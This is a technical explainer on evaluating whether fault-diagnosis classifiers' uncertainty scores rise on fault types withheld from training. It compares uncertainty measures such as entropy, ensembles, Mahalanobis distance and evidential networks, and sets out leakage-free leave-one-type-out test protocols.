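# Testing whether a detector's uncertainty rises for fault types it was never trained on

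## What an unseen fault type is and what the test asks

Fault diagnosis means working out from sensor readings whether a machine is healthy and, if it isn't, what is wrong with it. Classifiers now do much of this work. These programs learn from labelled recordings of past faults and assign one of those labels to each new recording. The recordings may be vibrations from a bearing, the sound of a motor, or temperatures and flows in a chemical plant. Li, Atoui and Li (2025) point out in *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* that historical data usually miss some fault categories, especially rare ones. A classifier will therefore eventually meet a fault that none of its labels describes.

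Many models output an uncertainty score with each label. The score should be higher when the model has less basis for its answer. Ideally, it rises on a new fault so that a person knows to look. To test this, researchers remove a known fault type from the training data, train the model on the rest, and then check the scores it gives to examples of the removed type.

### A classifier with no label that fits

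Jalayer, Jalayer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Learning Models for Fault Diagnosis of a Rotating Machinery*, describe a network that learns three conditions, C0, C1 and C2. Suppose C0 is the healthy state and the others are faults. If a third fault, C3, occurs, the network has no output for it, so it classifies C3 as either one of the known faults or healthy. They consider the second error possibly worse. A wrong fault name at least brings a mechanic to the machine, even if the mechanic then replaces the wrong part.

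The last step in most such networks is the softmax, a function that turns raw scores into positive numbers adding up to one across the known labels, so all of the probability has to go to known labels. An even spread would be a fair sign that no label fits, but ordinary training does not encourage one on inputs unlike the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. They attributed this to the exponential inside the softmax, which turns small differences between raw scores into large differences in probability.

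*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea of letting a classifier decline to answer to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970. It traces the term "distance rejection", for rejecting an input too unlike the training examples, to 1993. In one-class classification, a term from 1996, the model trains only on healthy data and flags whatever doesn't resemble it. This suits machines such as helicopter gearboxes, for which few recordings of catastrophic failure exist. Novelty detection, the search for inputs of a kind absent from training, had a two-part review by 2003. Open-set recognition, in which a classifier must sort the known classes and reject everything else, dates from 2013. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) treats novelty detection and open-set recognition as the roots of the present field.

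In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel used the top softmax probability itself as the score, treating a low value as suspicious. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), their paper also coined the phrase "out-of-distribution detection" and showed others how to evaluate it. Some of their experiments were set up like the fault test. They trained a text classifier on 15 of 20 newsgroup subjects and checked whether posts on the other five got lower probabilities. Those posts tended to get lower probabilities, though far from always.

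### Known, unseen and withheld types

A known type is a fault type with examples in the training data, and an unseen type has none. A withheld type is one that the evaluators have data for but remove from training, so that it can stand in for an unseen type. Because the evaluators choose it from faults that someone has already noticed, recorded and labelled, how well the results apply to a truly unseen fault depends on how similar the two are.

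Studies differ in which types they withhold. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) uses recordings of brain activity from eight seizure types. It treats the four types with at least 12 patients each as known and the four rarer ones, such as absence and myoclonic seizures, as unknown. This resembles real life, where rare types are the ones likely to be missing from the training data. Jalayer and colleagues instead leave out each of six bearing conditions in turn. One of the six is the healthy state, so that round instead tests how a network trained only on faults responds to a healthy machine.

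In-distribution data come from the same source as the training set, while out-of-distribution (OOD) data do not. Machine learning usually assumes that all future data will be in-distribution, which *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-world assumption. The border between the two kinds of data is not always clear. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened photographs in three steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and 38%. No single step clearly marks where the photographs stopped being in-distribution. A new fault type is a clearer case because its label is absent from the training set.

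Data can leave the training distribution because a new class appears, which the literature calls semantic shift, or because conditions change, which it calls covariate shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as separate axes. For example, a vision system might encounter a bicycle for the first time, or familiar objects at night. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) lists weather, lighting and sensor characteristics as typical changes of condition. For a machine, these would include changes in load, shaft speed or background noise, or a replacement sensor.

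The distinction matters because a model may still be right when only the conditions have changed. For example, the correct label for a cracked bearing is still available when the bearing runs at a new speed. A new class has no correct label available, so the model cannot be correct, as Guérin and colleagues observe.

An uncertainty score may respond to a new operating condition as well as a new fault. Li and colleagues plotted the internal features of their network for a simulated chemical plant and found that examples of a single fault fell into two separate clusters, one for each of two operating modes. An input far from every cluster could be a new fault, or it could be an old fault (or no fault) in a mode the training data lacked. A new fault and a new operating condition can also occur together, and *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization*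 (2026) tests bearings with unknown faults at changed speeds. A healthy machine under a new load is a case of benign novelty, an input unlike the training data that is not a fault. If a laboratory recorded the withheld fault at a different load from the rest, a rise in uncertainty might therefore be a response to the load.

Uncertainty can be epistemic or aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more or different data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives an example of each. A model trained on a hundred dogs and one cat would improve with more cats, while a ruler's markings never quite line up with the table, however often one measures. A new fault type should raise epistemic uncertainty, while a noisy recording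 of a known fault raises aleatoric uncertainty. If a score mixes the two, an operator cannot tell which has happened.

In practice, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can overlap. Jalayer and colleagues add noise to test recordings and classify the resulting uncertainty as aleatoric. But when noise never occurred in training, the uncertainty it causes also comes from a gap in the training data, so it is partly epistemic by the definition above.

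### Diagnosers and alarms

The model discussed so far has to identify the type of fault. Many systems only report "fault" or "no fault", and a new fault type poses a different problem for them.

A diagnoser has no correct label for an unseen fault type, so the only good outcome is a signal that no label fits. An alarm does have a correct label, because "fault" is right for any fault, including one that nobody has recorded before. An alarm that outputs "fault" with complete confidence has therefore succeeded, and its uncertainty need not rise. In the terms used above, the unseen type is a new class for the diagnoser but only an unusual member of an existing class for the alarm.

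There is some evidence that alarms can detect faults they were not trained on. In *Airborne Sound Analysis for the Detection of Bearing Faults in Railway Vehicles* (2023), a classifier was trained on the sound of one damaged motor bearing and its healthy counterpart, then tested on a different damaged bearing. It caught 87.4% of the damaged samples in one direction and 98.6% with the bearings swapped, while wrongly flagging about 2.5% and 12.8% of healthy ones. The test bearing was a new instance of damage and not really a new kind of fault, so the result is only partial evidence about unseen fault types. *Learning to Hear Broken Motors* (2025) reports that, under changed load, a classifier gave a quarter of the recordings of one fault type the other fault's name but did not mistake faults for normal running. Those errors would lead to the wrong spare part being sent if the system were used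 for diagnosis, but they would not affect an alarm, which only has to separate faults from normal running.

A single system can also do well at one of these jobs and worse at another, so a high OOD score does not show that it detects faults reliably. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), on a space launcher's engine, scores detection, diagnosis and OOD recognition separately. On the first of two test sets, the system caught every OOD case and reached 93% recall in diagnosis, but it detected only 69% of faults.

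Guérin and colleagues argue more generally that a monitor should detect the model's errors, and that novelty is only a proxy for error. For a diagnoser, an unseen fault type always means an error, because every label it can give is wrong. But an alarm can correctly report a fault of an unseen type, so a test that demands high uncertainty would penalize the railway classifier for being confident and correct.

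None of this makes alarms safe on new faults. An alarm trained on known faults learns what those faults look like, and the next one may look different. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) shows a supervised detector missing a downward drift in one sensor channel because no downward failure had occurred in its training window. *Toward Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2014) had raised the same concern about new classes of network attack. Labelled faults can even do harm. In the experiments in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2021), training on anomalies that resembled normal data tended to worsen detection of unseen anomalies of a different sort. A one-class alarm avoids this problem because it doesn't train on fault examples, but it is likely to flag more harmless new behaviour.

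When a new fault arrives, then, either system can raise the alarm or not, with high or low uncertainty.

| Output on a new fault | Uncertainty | Result for an alarm | Result for a diagnoser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a fault | Low | Correct | Wrong fault named with confidence; likely wrong repair |
| Names a fault | High | Correct, with a prompt to look closer | Wrong name, but a warning not to rely on it |
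| "Healthy" | High | Miss that a person can still catch | Miss that a person can still catch |
| "Healthy" | Low | Silent miss | Silent miss |

A silent miss is dangerous for everybody, because the machine keeps running and nothing prompts anyone to inspect it. A confident wrong name is dangerous only where people act on the name. A crew that strips the machine down after any alarm loses some time, but if the crew swaps the named part and restarts, the real fault remains. A "healthy" verdict with high uncertainty is only as safe as the procedure for responding to it, and if nobody reads the uncertainty score, it amounts to a silent miss.

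An alarm's uncertainty score is most useful on new faults that the alarm classifies as healthy. The alarm may already catch most of the withheld recordings, so an average over all of them can hide how the score behaves on the few it misses.

### Three readings of "uncertainty rises"

Even for a diagnoser, where a rise is clearly desirable, "uncertainty rises on the withheld type" can mean at least three different claims: that the average score is higher on the withheld type than on familiar data, that a recording of the withheld type usually scores higher than a familiar one, or that recordings of the withheld type cross the threshold at which the system raises a flag.

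Suppose a detector gives every familiar recording an uncertainty score of 0.10. Of ten recordings of a new fault, nine score 0.05 and one scores 0.95. The new fault's average is 0.14, which is higher than the familiar average only because of that one recording. The detector is less uncertain about the other nine than about familiar data.

Ranking can hold without the threshold, too. Say that 95 of 100 familiar recordings score 0.1 and the other five, which happen to be noisy, score 0.9, while every recording of the new fault scores 0.5. The new fault now outranks a familiar recording in 95% of pairs, which most people would call an excellent detector. But an operator who can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of familiar recordings has to set the threshold above 0.9, and at that setting the system catches nothing. (Move the new fault down to 0.12 and it still wins 95% of pairs, although its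 average is now below the familiar average of 0.14. Ranking does not even guarantee the average.)

A high detection rate at a low false-alarm rate does guarantee good ranking. A system that flags 90% of a new fault's recordings at a 1% false-alarm rate must correctly rank at least 89% of pairs of one new and one familiar recording, because every flagged new recording scores higher than every unflagged familiar one.

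Real detectors show the same gaps. The usual summary of ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random in-distribution one, with ties counted as half. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on pictures of clothing. The AUROC was 0.97, but some of the clothing still received very low uncertainty. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their digit network on typeset characters from the notMNIST dataset. The AUROC was 0.85, even though the average top probability on those characters was 92%. The ranking worked because digits tended to get even higher top probabilities, but anyone who took the 92% at face value would have trusted the network's answers on the characters.

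Jalayer and colleagues provide the clearest case for a machine fault. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the predicted probabilities are spread over many labels. Average entropy was higher on the class left out of training than on the others for every model in every round. They then used familiar data alone to set a threshold for flagging recordings. With the ball-bearing fault left out of training, a network using dropout (randomly switching off units over repeated runs to see how much the answer varies) flagged 54.9% of that fault's recordings, and a Bayesian network, which draws its weights from a probability distribution, flagged 47.0%. About half of the new fault's recordings were therefore not flagged, even though average entropy had risen in both networks.

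## How uncertainty is computed from a fault classifier

Entropy is one of several uncertainty scores that can be computed from a classifier. They differ mainly in which of the network's values they use.

Software cuts the continuous signal from a vibration sensor into short windows of, for example, 2,048 readings. The inner layers of the classifier's neural network turn each window into a few hundred numbers, called features. The last layer combines the features into one raw score, or logit, for each known label, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. An uncertainty score can be computed from the probabilities, the logits or the features. It can also be computed by comparing the probabilities from several networks, or by using a network that ends in something other than a softmax.

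### Scores from a single network

Suppose a bearing classifier has three labels (healthy, inner-ring fault and outer-ring fault) and its logits for one window are 4, 1 and 0. The softmax takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all three, which gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The simplest score is one minus the top probability:

1 − maxₖ pₖ

Here it equals 0.064. This score ignores how the remaining probability is divided among the other labels. Entropy takes every label into account:

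H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

With natural logarithms, entropy ranges from 0, when one label has all the probability, to log K, when K labels share it equally. The maximum for three labels is therefore 1.099, and the example window has an entropy of 0.274. Windows with the same top probability can have different entropies, so the two scores can disagree. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give an entropy of 0.693, while 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give 1.040.

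The energy score works on the logits oₖ directly:

E = −log Σₖ exp(oₖ)

Some versions of the energy score divide the logits by a constant, the temperature, before computing the energy, then multiply the result by the same constant. Unlike the softmax probabilities, energy depends on the overall size of the logits. The example window has an energy of −4.07. Lowering all three logits by 3 would raise the energy to −1.07 but leave the probabilities, and therefore the top-probability score and the entropy, unchanged. A higher energy counts as more uncertain, on the assumption that familiar inputs produce larger logits.

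All three scores work on an existing classifier without retraining. They need one pass through the network per window and a few lines of arithmetic.

### Repeated predictions

A single network gives no indication of how far its answer depends on accidents of training, such as the random starting weights. Other methods therefore compute M predictions for the same window and average them. If pₘₖ is the probability that member m gives to label k, the averaged prediction is

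qₖ = (1/M) Σₘ pₘₖ

The methods get their members in different ways. A deep ensemble is M copies of the network, each with its own random starting weights and its own order of training examples. The prediction of a Bayesian neural network is, in principle, an average over all possible weights θ, each weighted by how plausible the training data D make it:

p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so practitioners approximate the distribution over weights, draw M sets of weights from it and average their predictions. Monte Carlo dropout is an approximation that takes less compute. It keeps dropout on after training, so passing the same window through the network M times gives M slightly different predictions.

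The benchmark in *probly*, a software package by Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), illustrates how much computation uncertainty methods need. Its ensembles have ten members, while its Bayesian and dropout networks make 100 passes per input. Training on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, took about 3 hours for a single model and about 25 hours for an ensemble. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network, provided it has dropout layers. The benchmark's Bayesian network learns a mean and a standard deviation for most weights, which roughly doubles the number of values to store.

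### Splitting the entropy

The entropy of the averaged prediction can be high because every member is unsure or because confident members contradict one another. A short derivation separates the two. Because qₖ is an average over members,

H(q) = −Σₖ qₖ log qₖ = −(1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘₖ log qₖ

The logarithm on the right equals log pₘₖ − log(pₘₖ / qₖ). Substituting this gives

H(q) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + (1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘₖ log(pₘₖ / qₖ)

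The first term is the average entropy of the members' predictions, and it estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The second term estimates epistemic uncertainty. It is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the members' predictions from their mean, so it is never negative and is zero only when all members agree exactly. It also equals the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, which is how much one would learn about the label by finding out which member made the prediction.

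Consider four members and two labels, healthy and faulty.

| Outputs of the four members | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Two 99/1, two 1/99 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| All 99/1 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The top two rows have the same total entropy for different reasons. When all four members are undecided, the recording may be too noisy. When they contradict each other, the training data did not determine which class the recording belongs to.

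The bottom row is dangerous because the outputs look like this when every member confidently misreads a new fault as healthy. An ordinary recording of a healthy machine can produce the same four outputs, and then no formula that uses only those outputs can tell the two apart. A later section explains why separately trained networks would make the same mistake. In Valdenegro-Toro's digit test, Monte Carlo dropout still gave low entropy on some of the clothing pictures.

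The probability of error, which is one minus the top probability, can be split in the same way as entropy. Its epistemic part is exactly zero whenever all members favour the same label. If two members output 99/1 and two output 51/49, the mutual information is about 0.188, but the error-based measure is 0 because all four favour "healthy". Hofman and colleagues compared the two measures on identical ensembles trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with the similar but different classes of CIFAR-100 as OOD data. The AUROC was 0.90 with mutual information and 0.80 with the error-based measure. A study that reports only "we used an ensemble" therefore omits its choice of uncertainty measure, which can matter as much as the method.

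Saving compute can also easily remove most of the disagreement between an ensemble's members. A sub-ensemble trains ten final layers on top of one shared set of inner layers, which takes far less compute than training ten networks. In the same CIFAR-10 tests, its members rarely disagreed, so their disagreement carried almost no information, and its AUROC was about 0.50, no better than chance. Its predictions were still nearly as useful as the full ensemble's for deciding which familiar images to leave unclassified.

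### Distance in feature space

Another approach sets the probabilities aside and measures how far a window's features lie from those of the training windows. Plain distance would be misleading, since some features vary a great deal among perfectly ordinary recordings. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. With z for the features of the new window, μₖ for the average features of class k and Σ for the covariance matrix of the training features around their class averages, the score is

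minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

Suppose there are only two uncorrelated features, with variances of 4 and 0.25. A window 2 units from the nearest class average along the first feature scores 2²/4 = 1, which is unremarkable. A window the same distance away along the second feature scores 2²/0.25 = 16.

The method estimates the averages and the covariance in one pass over the training data. Each new window then requires one network pass and some matrix arithmetic. The covariance estimate is poor when there are hundreds of features and few recordings, as is common for faults. With fewer recordings than features, the covariance matrix has no inverse unless it is adjusted.

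Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), a closely related method, fits a separate Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and scores a new window by the negative logarithm of the density that these Gaussians together assign to it. It also constrains the network during training so that clearly different inputs keep different features. Without a constraint of this kind, a network may map a new fault onto the features of a known one, and no distance measure can then tell them apart.

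### Evidential networks

An evidential network aims to get epistemic uncertainty from a single pass. It replaces the softmax with a function that turns each logit into a non-negative number eₖ, the evidence for class k. Adding one to each gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities:

αₖ = eₖ + 1,  S = Σₖ αₖ,  pₖ = αₖ / S,  u = K / S

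The uncertainty score is u. It equals 1 when there is no evidence for any class and falls towards 0 as evidence accumulates.

With three classes, evidence of 27, 0 and 0 gives a top probability of 0.93 and u = 0.1. No evidence for any class gives three equal probabilities and u = 1. Evidence of 9 for each class also gives three equal probabilities, but u is again 0.1. A softmax output cannot distinguish these last two cases, although the first could be a new fault and the second a familiar kind of recording that is hard to classify. In theory, this makes evidential networks well suited to the fault test.

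Training is difficult because no training example comes with a correct amount of evidence. The standard loss adds the expected squared error of the class probabilities to a penalty on evidence for the wrong classes, but it does not directly set the amount of evidence for an unfamiliar input. A posterior network, or PostNet, derives the evidence from density instead. It sets αₖ = 1 + Nₖ P(z | k), where Nₖ is the number of training examples in class k and P(z | k) is the estimated density of that class at the features z. Far from all training data, the density is near zero, so u is near 1. Both methods need one network pass per window, but an existing softmax classifier has to be retrained to use either.

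### How the families compare

Hofman and colleagues used the same network design for every method in their benchmark and trained on ImageNet. Their near OOD data were images of classes that resemble the ImageNet classes but are not among them, and their far OOD data were textures and photographs of plants and animals. They computed the AUROC of each method's own epistemic score, averaged over three runs. The table lists some of the results.

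| Method | Trained networks | Passes per input | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 1 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 100 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Bayesian network | 1 | 100 | 0.748 | 0.778 |
| Deep ensemble | 10 | 10 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper | 10 | 10 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| DDU | 1 | 1 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Evidential network | 1 | 1 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
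| PostNet | 1 | 1 | 0.547 | 0.564 |

The single network is a strong baseline. Monte Carlo dropout with a hundred passes only matched it. The deep ensemble was clearly better on far OOD data but gained only 0.006 on near OOD data. The near OOD gain may have been small partly because all ten members started from the same pretrained weights. On CIFAR-10, where the members were trained from scratch, the ensemble scored 0.901 on near OOD data, compared with 0.872 for the single network.

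The credal wrapper uses the same ten networks as the ensemble, so its advantage comes entirely from its formula. For each class, it takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives. It then considers every set of class probabilities within those ranges, and its score is the highest entropy among them minus the lowest. Temperature scaling, a simpler change, divides all the logits of a single network by one constant chosen on held-out familiar data. It raised the far-OOD AUROC to 0.803 with almost no extra computation.

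DDU's performance depended heavily on the choice of OOD data. It beat the single network on far OOD data but fell well behind it on near OOD data. A new bearing fault recorded on the same machine with the same sensor is probably closer to the near case, though this is a guess by analogy with photographs. The benchmark has no results for the plain Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet. Hofman and colleagues recommend deep ensembles as the most consistent choice across their tasks, and DDU where training several networks takes too much compute.

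They also place evidential models among the worst performers. This fits PostNet, which came last on both kinds of OOD data and was barely better than chance. It slightly underrates the original evidential network, which beat four non-evidential methods on far OOD data and five on near. On CIFAR-10, that network scored 0.861 on near OOD data, against 0.838 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.828 for the Bayesian network. It is still a poor choice, because it needs special training and did worse than a single ordinary softmax network.

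### The dispute over evidential networks

Several groups think the idea is sound and the training is at fault, but they locate the fault in different places.

Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, report that an evidential network learns nothing from training examples that receive no evidence, even though their labels are available. A network learns from an example through the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if the logits changed. In an evidential network, the gradient contains the slope of the function that turns logits into evidence, and this slope approaches zero as the evidence does. When they trained an evidential network on four handwritten digits, it got stuck at 50% accuracy because two of the four were in the zero-evidence region. On CIFAR-100, a standard evidential model reached about 36% accuracy, nearly 40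 points below a softmax model.

This problem affects novelty detection as well as accuracy. If the classifier finds no evidence for any class in a recording of a familiar type, u = 1, the maximum, so an unseen fault cannot score higher. The fix adds a loss term, −u·o, when the correct class has a negative logit o. This term pushes the logit up most strongly when there is no evidence, and the push weakens as evidence grows.

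Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, address the opposite problem, too much evidence. The standard penalty covers only the wrong classes, while the squared-error part of the loss keeps shrinking as S grows, so training rewards ever larger evidence for the correct class. The network can increase this evidence by inflating its features and weights, and then even random noise can produce high evidence and a low u. Their method penalizes evidence for all classes and computes evidence from the angle between the features and a learned reference direction for each class. Because the angle doesn't depend on the length of the feature vector, the evidence is bounded. They report better OOD detection than earlier evidential models.

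The two diagnoses are compatible, since a network can give some training examples no evidence and others far too much. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead rebuilds the method from Bayesian statistics. It treats evidence as a count of imaginary observations added to a prior belief, and lets the weight of that prior change with the amount of evidence. With CIFAR-10 as training data and photographs of house numbers as OOD data, this raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 79.1% for the original evidential network to 92.6%. With CIFAR-100 as OOD data, the area rose only from 84.2% to 85.4%, below the 87.7% of an earlier variant, and the results varied by several points between runs.

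These figures are not comparable with the AUROCs above, because the area under the precision-recall curve depends on the proportion of familiar to OOD images and AUROC does not. Liu and colleagues also took their baseline results from earlier papers and released models instead of training all the models the same way. Hofman and colleagues did so, but their ImageNet comparison includes none of these three repairs, so it is still unknown whether a repaired evidential network would beat a plain softmax network there.

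Better training may not answer a deeper objection to evidential uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty should vanish with unlimited data, and critics have shown that evidential uncertainty does not. Liu and colleagues accept this, but argue that u instead measures how spread out the plausible class probabilities are for one input, given fixed network weights. As they corrupted CIFAR-10 images more heavily, u rose along with other measures of that spread, while disagreement within an ensemble changed differently. On their account, even a well-trained evidential network does not estimate the same quantity as an ensemble's mutual information.

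### What OOD detection leaves out

The comparison so far assumes that a good epistemic score is one that separates OOD inputs from familiar ones. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, July 2026) rejects that assumption. It argues that OOD detection is a different task, so we would learn little about epistemic uncertainty from even a perfect result on it.

Their argument starts from the score that the best possible OOD detector would compute. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this score is the ratio p_ood(x) / p_id(x), which compares how common an input is in the OOD data with how common it is in the familiar data. The ratio doesn't depend on the labels or the classifier, so it can be high for a healthy machine under a new load that the classifier handles correctly, and low for a familiar recording that the classifier gets wrong.

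Epistemic uncertainty can also be measured as regret, which is the classifier's expected error on an input minus the expected error of the best possible predictor. Suppose recordings exactly like a given one come from an inner-ring fault 60% of the time and from an outer-ring fault 40% of the time. The best predictor answers "inner ring" and is wrong 40% of the time. A classifier that answers "outer ring" is wrong 60% of the time, so its regret is 0.2. The remaining 0.4 of its expected error is aleatoric. For an exact Bayesian model, expected regret under logarithmic loss equals the mutual information in the entropy split.

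Paplhám and colleagues score a method by rejecting the inputs to which it gives the highest uncertainty and computing the average regret on the rest. They repeat this for every possible share of rejected inputs and rescale the result so that the best possible ordering scores 0 and a random one scores 1. The score requires the true label probabilities, which ordinary datasets lack, so they use datasets in which many people labelled each image and treat the distribution of those labels as the true probabilities. One such dataset is CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty labels per image.

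On CIFAR-10H they ranked fourteen methods by regret and by OOD detection. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 for near OOD data and 0.04 for far, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Chance variation between training runs does not explain the low correlations, since regret rankings from two runs correlated at 0.93. The correlations were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47, on a dataset of faces with many guesses of each person's age. On CIFAR-10H they rose to between 0.22 and 0.53 under other measures of error.

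Regret can also fail to reflect errors on new faults. If the best possible predictor is limited to the known labels, it misclassifies every recording of an unseen type, just as the classifier does. The classifier's regret, counted in errors, is then zero, however confident it is in the wrong label. Measuring regret also requires labels from many people for each recording, which few machine datasets include. Paplhám and colleagues advise researchers to state which decision an uncertainty score is meant to support. If the decision is whether to send someone to inspect a fault that has no label, it is more relevant to test whether the score separates withheld fault types from familiar data. But the near-zero correlations on CIFAR-10H suggest that the same score may not reliably identify known faults that the classifier has mislabelled.

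## How to withhold a fault type from training

The basic way to test whether a score separates withheld faults from familiar data is to delete one fault class, train on the rest and compare the scores. The withheld type can still influence the detector through decisions people make after removing it. The familiar test data may also resemble the training data far more closely than any data the machine will produce in service, which makes the withheld type stand out more than it should.

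### The procedure

1. List the fault types, and note which part, machine, session, load and sensor each recording came from. Without these notes, nobody can tell later whether the score responded to the fault or to the recording conditions.
2. Set aside test data from the familiar types, including healthy machines. Assign whole recordings to training or test, or better still whole physical parts, and cut them into windows afterwards. This keeps near-copies of the training windows out of the test.
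3. Remove one fault type from the training data and from every later choice: the features, the scaling, the point at which training stops, the method and the alarm threshold. This prevents the evaluators from fitting the detector to a fault that should be new to it.
4. Train the detector from scratch on what remains. A network that once trained on all the types may keep features it learned from the withheld one, even after retraining without it.
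5. Score the familiar test data and the withheld type, with the same preprocessing for both. A high score on the withheld type means little if ordinary recordings score just as high.
6. Put the type back, remove another and repeat the steps from the removal onwards. A single withheld type may happen to be unusually easy or unusually hard.
7. Report every type separately. A detector that flags every recording of four types and none of a fifth has an average detection rate of 80%, which hides the fault it always misses.

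### Keeping the withheld type out of later choices

Feature selection can leak information about a fault type into training even after engineers have removed its examples. Suppose they start with 200 candidate features and keep the 20 that best separate the labelled classes. If the withheld fault is one of those classes, they will keep features that reveal it and that they might otherwise have dropped. Scaling can also leak information if its averages and ranges come from the whole dataset. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, recommend fitting all such steps on the training data alone. According to *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data from industrial control systems, splitting recordings by time does not solve the problem because scaling and thresholds can still draw on the test data.

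A withheld fault type can influence the detector through the choice of when to stop training, which is easy to overlook. Performance on the withheld type can rise and fall from one epoch (a pass through the training data) to the next, so choosing the epoch that performs best on that type means using the withheld data. Yao, Hou and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* that for most earlier methods of finding anomalies in video, the best epoch was chosen on the test set. When they scored the last epoch instead, AR-Net, one of the oldest methods of its kind, beat newer and more complex ones. They attribute this partly to the stricter rule for choosing an epoch.

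Choosing a method by its result on the withheld type creates a similar bias. If ten methods are equally good and their measured AUROCs vary independently by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.03, the highest-scoring one will on average look about 0.05 better than it is.

Jalayer and colleagues set their alarm threshold in two ways. The first uses only validation data from familiar classes. The second uses validation data that include the withheld class and picks the threshold with the best F1 score, which balances missed faults against false alarms. This leaks information about the withheld fault, and an operator could not choose a threshold this way for a fault that nobody has recorded. The leak did not raise the detection rate, because the second threshold was always higher than the first and so flagged fewer withheld recordings, as well as fewer familiar ones.

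### Separate types for tuning and testing

Evaluators can withhold a second fault type and use it to choose settings, since familiar data may not show which settings cope well with new faults. Tan, Jin and colleagues (2020) described an early version of this method in *Generalizing Fault Detection Against Domain Shifts Using Stratification-Aware Cross-Validation*. Working with alarms, they first set aside one subgroup of faults for the final test. They then withheld each remaining subgroup from training in turn and used it to compare settings, so a setting that worked only on familiar faults would do badly. Ordinary k-fold cross-validation doesn't test settings on new subgroups, because it splits the data at random and every subgroup appears in both training and validation.

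Tan and colleagues tested their method on faults in a chiller, in air-handling units and in a power network. In the eight of 44 subgroups they plotted, it missed fewer withheld faults than k-fold cross-validation or a single random validation set. In the others, ordinary validation already missed almost nothing, perhaps because the withheld faults resembled known ones, as they suggest. The evidence for their method therefore comes only from the hard cases. They also write that they kept the five settings with "the highest test scores", so it is unclear whether the final test influenced the choice.

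Roy, Mili and Boker (2026), in *A Multi-directional Meta-Learning Framework for Class-Generalizable Anomaly Detection*, use a three-way split for network attacks. The network first learns what normal traffic looks like. It then adjusts the boundary between normal and anomalous traffic using 5 to 50 examples from each of several attack families, and other families are reserved for the test. This is a sound design, but their plot of AUROC during training includes the test families, and they write that early stopping lets them select a model that does well on both groups of attack families. If they chose the stopping point from that plot, they used the test families to select the model.

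### How many types to withhold, and which

The table compares three ways to split a dataset that has six fault types plus healthy recordings.

| Split | Fault types in training | Types for tuning | Types in the test | Networks to train per setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave one type out | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Three-way, all combinations | 4 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Train on one type | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

The three-way split needs 15 networks, one for each pair of types left out. Evaluators can use a network trained without types A and B twice, first with A for tuning and B for the test, then with the roles swapped. The other two splits require less training, but the evaluators have to fix their settings in advance or choose them on types the network was trained on.

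Leaving one fault type out of training simulates a machine with a long maintenance record that then fails in a new way, whereas training on a single fault type simulates one that has failed in only one way so far. Training on a single type is mainly useful for testing alarms, because a model that diagnoses faults would have only two possible labels.

Neither split controls how different the withheld types are from the rest. Yao and colleagues do this in their benchmark of 36 anomaly detectors, which they call WSADBench. They measure how far each type of anomaly lies from the average normal example in feature space, then build three settings:

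- known anomalies far from normal, unknown ones near
- known anomalies near normal, unknown ones far
- both near normal.

Within each setting, they vary the share of test anomalies that come from unknown types, from none to all.

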